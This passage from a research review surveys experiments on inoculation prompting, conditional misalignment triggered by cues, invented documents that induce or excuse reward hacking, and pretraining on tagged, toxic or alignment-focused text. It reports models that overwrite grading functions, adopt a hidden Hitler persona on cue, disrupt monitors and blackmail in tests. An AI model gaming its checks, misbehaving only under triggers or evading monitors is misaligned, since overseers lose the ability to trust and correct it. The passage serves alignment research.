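The tests so far measured behaviour without the training instruction. A model could pass them by learning to misbehave only in conversations that resemble its training data. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment, and found it after inoculation and after two other common remedies. They asked the models Betley and colleagues' usual questions, first without and then with cues from the training data. For most of the models in the table, the cue was a request to format the answer as a string of Python code, and for the model trained on the lesson data, a mention of preparing materials for a class.

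| Model and training | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | Misaligned answers, with cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code mixed with harmless chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, the same mixture | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 harmless chats | Near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users requested for lessons | Near zero | 7.1% |

These results qualify two reassuring findings. Wang and colleagues had reversed misalignment with a little training on good advice, but here a little misalignment remained even after much longer training on harmless chat. Betley and colleagues had found no misalignment in models trained on insecure code written for teaching. That still holds for GPT-4o, which gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time with the classroom cue, but not for GPT-4.1.

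After inoculation, it was harder to predict which prompts would trigger misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "evil assistant" prompt. The trained model gave misaligned answers under some harmless system prompts, including "You are a direct, honest assistant". The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

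An experiment with a hidden persona had the most extreme result. The training data contained 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format, among 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model identified itself as Hitler in 31% of its answers to questions that used that format. The researchers then added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training data. Seven of the ten models trained this way identified themselves as Hitler at most 1% of the time. When the prompt included this instruction, however, the rate was close to 100%. The rate was also substantial in some models when the prompt included the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". A different inoculation prompt suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar prompts brought it back.

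Similarity in wording to the inoculation prompt is therefore a poor predictor of which prompts will bring the behaviour back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* found that a prompt is more likely to do so if it puts the model into an internal state like the one the inoculation prompt produced. Developers could use this to search for triggers, at least when they know which inoculation prompt was used.

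Dubiński and colleagues list several differences between these experiments and Anthropic's training that could limit how far the results apply. Anthropic's models learned from their own attempts, wrote out their reasoning and practised a milder kind of misconduct. To examine the first difference, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction to answer wrongly. When the test included that instruction, 21.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if Qwen3-32B had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. After GPT-4.1 trained on its own answers, similar and opposite instructions no longer triggered misalignment. Training on its own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

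Reasoning also helped. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate with the instruction present was 18.4% after training on answers that Qwen3-32B had written without reasoning, and 3.1% when the training data included Qwen's reasoning, which often noted that the user wanted a wrong answer. When the researchers deleted that reasoning from the training data and kept only the final answers, the rate was 6.3%, so the reasoning text accounts for only part of the improvement.

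Inoculation can still help even if it leaves a model conditionally misaligned. A model that misbehaves only after certain cues will usually misbehave less often than one that misbehaves everywhere, and Dubiński and colleagues say that the remedies may still be worth using. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* found that some of the protection remained even when the test included the inoculation prompt. The greater danger is that a developer sees no misconduct on standard questions and concludes that it is gone.

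### Would any fixed prompt do?

Riché and Warncke (2026) argue in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that part of the benefit of inoculation may have nothing to do with what the prompt means. If a sentence appears in every training example, the model can tie everything it learns from them, good or bad, to that sentence. A test without the sentence will then find less misconduct, and perhaps less skill.

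Researchers repeated seven experiments from the two original papers and added irrelevant prompts, such as a fact about the rotation of Venus. Some of these prompts also reduced emergent misalignment. The researchers then replaced the single inoculation prompt with thousands of rewordings, so that the model could not rely on one fixed sentence. This eliminated the benefit of inoculation in the insecure-code experiment. In a simpler experiment, where the model was meant to learn French but not playfulness, rewording restored most of the French and only slightly increased the playfulness.

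Riché and Warncke describe a second way to misread the results. If an instruction asks for exactly what the data show, the loss is low from the start, so the model learns hardly anything. The misconduct stays rare, but the model also fails to pick up skills that the data could have taught.

Their evidence also has weaknesses. They trained only one model for each data point and used weaker models than GPT-4.1. In one experiment, irrelevant prompts made the traits spread more widely instead of suppressing them. Both original papers also included irrelevant prompts as a control. In Tan and colleagues' test on insecure code, a prompt that closely resembled the successful one but didn't mention the flaw in the code gave no protection.

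Conditioning on a fixed prompt also doesn't seem to explain why the GPT-4.1 models kept writing insecure code but lost their broader malice, since it should have weakened both. Conditioning may weaken the distant effects of training before it weakens the behaviour that the data show directly. Both mechanisms probably contribute, in proportions that seem to vary between experiments.

### The right words

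Small changes in wording can greatly affect how well inoculation works. In Wichers and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, the prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" made the model less likely to agree with users who were wrong, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" removed much of the effect. Tan and colleagues found that prompts mentioning malice reduced misalignment from insecure code more than prompts that mentioned only evil.

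The prompt also has to describe misconduct that the developer may not know about. In a comment on the two papers' joint announcement, *Inoculation prompting*, a reader proposed using one general instruction for all training, to obtain reward by any means. A researcher from the coding experiments replied that general instructions had worked less well than specific ones. A general instruction doesn't tell the model which cheat to use, so it doesn't make the cheat in the data much more likely.

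Anthropic, by contrast, found that general prompts work well in reinforcement learning. *Alex Mallen's Shortform* suggests that the difference may have a simple mechanical cause. A plausible one is that in reinforcement learning, the model writes each cheat itself with the instruction in view, so the instruction has already made any cheat it finds fairly likely. A fixed dataset, however, can contain cheats that the model would never have thought of.

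It is also unclear how to handle training data that is only partly bad. Tan and colleagues used a dataset in which half the code was insecure, and the insecure examples contained an unusual trigger word. The plain "evil assistant" prompt did little. A prompt that described the model as evil only when an unusual word appeared did work, even though it didn't name the word. But when Wichers and colleagues used equal numbers of honest and cheating programs and asked for cheating in every prompt, all of their inoculation prompts worked. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which result is typical.

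*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts often failed to elicit bad medical advice or broad misalignment, possibly because the untrained model refused harmful requests. The best prompt found in ten attempts at rewording asked the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor". The paper proposes replacing the prompt with an adapter, an add-on to the model that supplies the unwanted trait during training. An adapter gives no information about what is allowed, so if it works as well as a prompt or better, making the misconduct unsurprising matters more than permitting it.

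Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation when they replicated Anthropic's experiment. Their replication produced only uneven misalignment, and many of the scores were low to begin with, so a modest benefit would have been hard to detect. Anthropic started from strong misalignment on all its tests, which left far more to reduce.

Even when inoculation succeeds, the model may not do what the official rule requires. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* retested the arithmetic task with problems designed to rule out shortcuts, and inoculated models rarely corrected a user's wrong answer. Correcting a user takes more than withholding praise, and the training data of Wichers and colleagues contained no examples of it because every user in that data was right.

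## Do documents about misconduct teach the same thing as examples of it?

An inoculation prompt is a short text about misconduct that accompanies an example of it. Language models also train on many texts about misconduct that have no accompanying example. When a Baltimore officer writes up a baseless stop, the report is an example of misconduct, because writing it was part of the officer's conduct. The Justice Department's investigative report is a document about that conduct, as are editorials that condemn it and blog posts that excuse it. Internet text contains both kinds, often on the same page. It includes transcripts in which AI systems cheat and many essays about why they do.

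Training uses the same loss for documents about misconduct and examples of it. A model can learn the misconduct in an example by imitation alone, but a document about misconduct gives it no cheating to imitate. For the document to change behaviour, the model has to connect a general statement, such as that a certain assistant cheats, to its own actions in a later task whose prompt doesn't repeat the statement. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning.

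### Describing a cheat without showing one

Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two sets of invented documents. In the first, Anthropic's model Claude wants to maximise its reward above all else and always cheats when it can. In the second, Claude wants to do what the user intends and never cheats. Neither set contains a demonstration, and terms related to cheating and rewards are about equally common in both, so exposure to the vocabulary alone can't explain a difference between models trained on them. The first set was larger, at 150 million tokens against 92 million, but most of the change in behaviour came within the first 59 million tokens.

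The main test used office-style tasks that encourage a model to please the grader, such as listing as many wealthy potential donors as possible for a political campaign. The researchers also checked the model's private reasoning for mentions of maximising reward. The table gives results for the largest model in an internal series and for a version of Claude Haiku.

| Model | Documents | Reward hacking | Reasoning about reward |
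|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | None | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| Largest | Claude always cheats | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| Largest | Claude never cheats | 3.5% | 2.2% |
| Haiku | None | 4.1% | 0.1% |
| Haiku | Claude always cheats | 7.2% | 4.5% |
| Haiku | Claude never cheats | 2.9% | 0.3% |

Documents can therefore push behaviour in either direction, although this pattern did not hold in two of the smaller models. Even the documents about an honest Claude made the largest model think about reward more often. Some of these documents argued that following the user's intent is the best way to earn reward, which still links Claude with wanting reward.

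After a little training that rewarded only correct formatting, the Haiku model given the first set of documents agreed more often with users' politics, a form of flattery. The documents also made open cheating more likely, though it remained very rare. In a programming test with a known loophole, the model tried to overwrite the grading function in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the model without documents.

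Realistic further training brought the overwriting back to about zero, whether it used example conversations or reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless answers. The training also removed the increase in deception, except in one version where deceptive reasoning stayed at 1.5% instead of 0.1%. Smaller effects on flattery and ordinary reward hacking often survived, though some were too small to distinguish from chance.

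In another experiment, Hu and colleagues first used ordinary fine-tuning, which reduced reasoning about reward to a low level in every model. They then used reinforcement learning with a grader that accepted both cheats and honest solutions. All the models cheated more, but those trained on documents about a cheating Claude reasoned about reward much more often than the others. As in Countdown-Code, earlier training data had an effect that a test before reinforcement learning could have missed.

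### Documents that excuse cheating

If a sentence in the prompt can keep misconduct from spreading, documents with the same message might do so in advance, even when the developer doesn't control the later training. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (September 2026) tested this idea. They had a language model write about 56,000 invented documents (200 million tokens) in which cheating by AI systems is useful because it shows developers which checks need repair. One imitates a magazine article from 2035 that recounts how the industry came to value such cheating. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary ones.

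The training worked by every check of belief. The model endorsed the new view more often than the original model did, both when asked directly and in tasks where the view mattered only indirectly. It mostly kept to the view when a prompt warned that its recent training was false, and when another model argued against the view over four turns. It also rated its own cheating programs more favourably.

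The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, using a prompt that described two ways to cheat. They measured misalignment by averaging ten scores between 0 and 1. Eight came from an automated auditor that put the model in 101 risky scenarios. The other two came from tests of whether the model would frame a colleague or disrupt a monitor.

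The four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while the five without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36 (p = 0.008, the lowest possible with so few runs). When a prompt permitted or requested cheating during training, the original model also learned to cheat, but it scored about as low as models that had never learned to. Putting the excuse in the prompt prevented the spread, even though documents containing much the same excuse made it worse.

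Part of the gap existed before any model had cheated. The documents alone raised the score for disrupting a monitor from about 0 to about 0.9, and Jose and Stastny aren't sure why. Excluding that test, the misalignment score of the model trained on the documents rose from 0.298 to 0.432 as it learned to cheat, while the original model's rose only from 0.265 to 0.298. When the researchers closed the loopholes and repeated the training, the model with the documents reached just 0.334, so most of its increase came from cheating. It also learned to cheat sooner, but this doesn't explain the gap, because both groups ended up cheating almost every time and the misalignment of the runs with documents stopped rising once they did.

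### Adding a link and breaking one

Jose and Stastny's explanation is that documents can add an association more easily than they can override one. A model presumably learned to associate cheating with bad character during its original training, which used thousands of times more text than the invented documents contain. More documents about cheating may even have strengthened that association, whether they supported or contradicted it.

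As a positive control, the researchers tried to create a link that the model didn't already have. They generated about 19,000 documents in which AI systems that cheat also tend to be consequentialists, who judge actions only by their results. A model trained on these documents gave consequentialist reasons on ethical questions much more often after it learned to cheat. Neither the documents alone nor cheating alone had a comparable effect. The researchers also cite another group's experiment, in which documents linked a taste for certain cheeses with pro-American values, and training on one trait then brought out the other.

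The control shows that documents can influence what a model learns from later misconduct. The two experiments differ in subject as well as in whether a link already existed, so the control doesn't isolate the difficulty of overriding one. A stricter test would create a link with one set of documents and then try to break it with another set of the same size.

The failure may also have a simpler explanation. The invented magazine article praises systems that find loopholes "and tell us about them", and one of the questions used to check the new belief describes a system that reports its loophole to its developers. In reinforcement learning, the model exploited the loopholes without having to report them, so it could have accepted the article's argument and still regarded its own behaviour as misconduct. The model's favourable judgements of its own programs count against this explanation, but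 they may only show what it writes when asked for an opinion. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents about the specific cheats might have worked better. They tested one model on one set of tasks and used LoRA, so training all the weights or using far more text could also change the result.

The gap between stated views and behaviour is the most worrying part of the experiment for people who check models by questioning them. Nobody has tested this case, but a language model trained on both Baltimore's stop reports and the Justice Department's investigation might correctly explain why the stops were unlawful, then draft reports that justify new stops on the same grounds.

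### Labelling bad text

Developers can also label bad text instead of deleting it, which puts the judgement next to the misconduct. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) did this in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They worked on pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training. A program scored each sentence or line of the training text, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" tag in front of it. When generating text, the trained model started from the "good" tag.

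If a share q of the text is bad, ordinary training teaches the model the mixture

P(text) = q P(text | bad) + (1 − q) P(text | good).

Tags mark whether each action was permitted, information that the imitation loss lacks. A model trained on tagged data learns forbidden and permitted behavior separately, and developers then use only the permitted behavior. In the example of the empty intersection, where 70 of 100 drivers rolled through, the model could learn steering from all 100 drivers and still stop every time when it starts from the "good" tag.

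The experiments used small models with 124 million parameters. Tags reduced the average toxicity score of the generated text from 0.0141 to 0.0011. They also reduced leaks of personal information and violations of Python's official style guide, which many programmers break. Filtering was competitive with tags and did better on the style guide. On two of the three tasks, however, it moved the model's output furthest from that of GPT-3, a much stronger model used as a benchmark for general ability.

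Tagging throughout pretraining gave a better score on personal information (0.0013) than tagging only in the second half (0.0018; lower is better). An adversary could still find prompts that made the tagged models produce bad text. The value of tagging also depends on how well the scorer recognises bad text.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, used both tags and rewriting to train models with 1.7 billion parameters. Rewriting turns a record into a document about it. For instance, a web page displaying a souvenir postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. The researchers then gave the models safety training, followed by harmless mathematics training, which tends to weaken the effects of safety training. Afterward, they measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

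| Text used in pretraining | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text plus rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same plus refusals of harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The same plus moral lessons | 20.0% |

Adding tags and steering the output away from text likely to carry one brought the rate down to 8.4%. Maini and colleagues think the model trained only on the safest text did worst because it had never been trained on unsafe material and so hadn't learned how to respond to it. When tags appeared only in fine-tuning, compliance stayed at about 30%, so their effect depended on including them from the start of training.

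### Toxic text that makes correction easier

Bad text may be useful even without labels if later training corrects the model. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, up to 25% of the total. These posts are records in the sense used here, because the text itself is abusive.

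The table compares toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, for models trained on data with either no 4chan text or 10% 4chan text. Steering pushes the model's internal activity away from toxicity, and preference training teaches the model to favour the better of two answers.

| Correction | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
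| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model that had trained on abuse was more toxic at first but less toxic after every correction. With steering, the benefit peaked when abuse made up around 10% of the training data, and the model became harder to correct when the share rose further. Strong steering gave the 10% model its score of 2.6 but also made it noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, while weak steering did little harm to its predictions.

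Li and colleagues explain the result by how a model stores concepts. It has more concepts than internal dimensions, so their directions overlap. They measure the entanglement of concept i as

max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j,

where v is a concept's direction, scaled to length 1. If toxicity overlaps with some harmless concept by 0.8, removing one unit of toxicity also shifts the harmless concept by 0.8. In a toy model, entanglement fell as a rare kind of data became more common. In the larger models, simple classifiers could detect toxicity from internal activity more accurately after training on 4chan text.

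This doesn't mean developers should add cheating transcripts to their data. Li and colleagues' corrections targeted toxicity directly, and an automatic scorer could recognise it. In Countdown-Code, the later training rewarded the misconduct instead. Li and colleagues leave open whether their result holds for traits other than toxicity.

### Documents about good conduct

The most favourable evidence that documents can teach behaviour comes from descriptions of AI systems behaving well. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters, varying only the text about AI. Each test question asked the model to choose between two actions. In one, an AI designing its successor could make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The invented documents made up about 1% of the training text and covered the situations in one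 of the two groups of questions, but not the other.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations in the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Removing discussion of AI helped, but adding good examples to unfiltered text helped much more. Many of these examples describe an AI that considers the bad option and explains why it rejects it. After the same fine-tuning, and with a prompt asking for helpful and harmless answers, the model trained on the good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on documents about misaligned AI also ended up better than the ordinary model, which is similar to the 4chan result.

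Choosing between two written options is very different from acting, however. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the same documents on a model similar to the company's o4-mini. After pretraining, one copy was trained on 230,000 documents about aligned AI, a second on the same number about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. All three then had reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning, without safety training.

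On the two-option questions, the copies still differed in the expected order, though by less. In conversation tests, copies trained on either set of documents did at least as well as those trained without them, and copies trained on the misaligned set did best on one test of concern for human well-being. On tests where the model acted as an agent, including programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating, the averages didn't differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that either set may make the subject of misconduct more prominent, so that the model learns good behaviour more easily later. It also suggests that the documents may have helped the models recognise tests.

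Anthropic had more lasting success. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave, and on stories about AI systems that act admirably. This reduced the rate of blackmail in a contrived test from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a separate experiment, models trained on documents about the constitution kept their advantage through reinforcement learning.

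The two companies' results conflict less than they seem to, because both the documents and the later training differed. OpenAI used short fictional scenarios, while Anthropic's documents set out a whole character and the reasons behind it. Anthropic's reinforcement learning then used tasks that target harmful behaviour, so the model kept practising what the documents described, whereas OpenAI's covered only technical skills. An experiment that swapped the documents or the later training would show which difference matters more.

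Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether adding reasons works better than giving examples alone. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant passes up an unethical shortcut, in situations much like those in the test. This reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the transcripts also explained the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. The most efficient data was 3 million tokens of conversation in which the assistant faced no such temptation itself but advised users on their own dilemmas. It worked as well as 85 million tokens of the transcripts with reasons.

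Documents and examples also work well together. In another experiment by Anthropic, models trained on documents about their intended conduct and then on examples of good behaviour did better than models trained on the examples alone. This held for every number of examples tested, from 1,250 to 80,000.

These results don't show that good documents protect a model that later learns to cheat. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in tasks that encourage it. Tice and colleagues tested a related case and found that their documents about aligned AI did not protect against further training of the kind that causes emergent misalignment.
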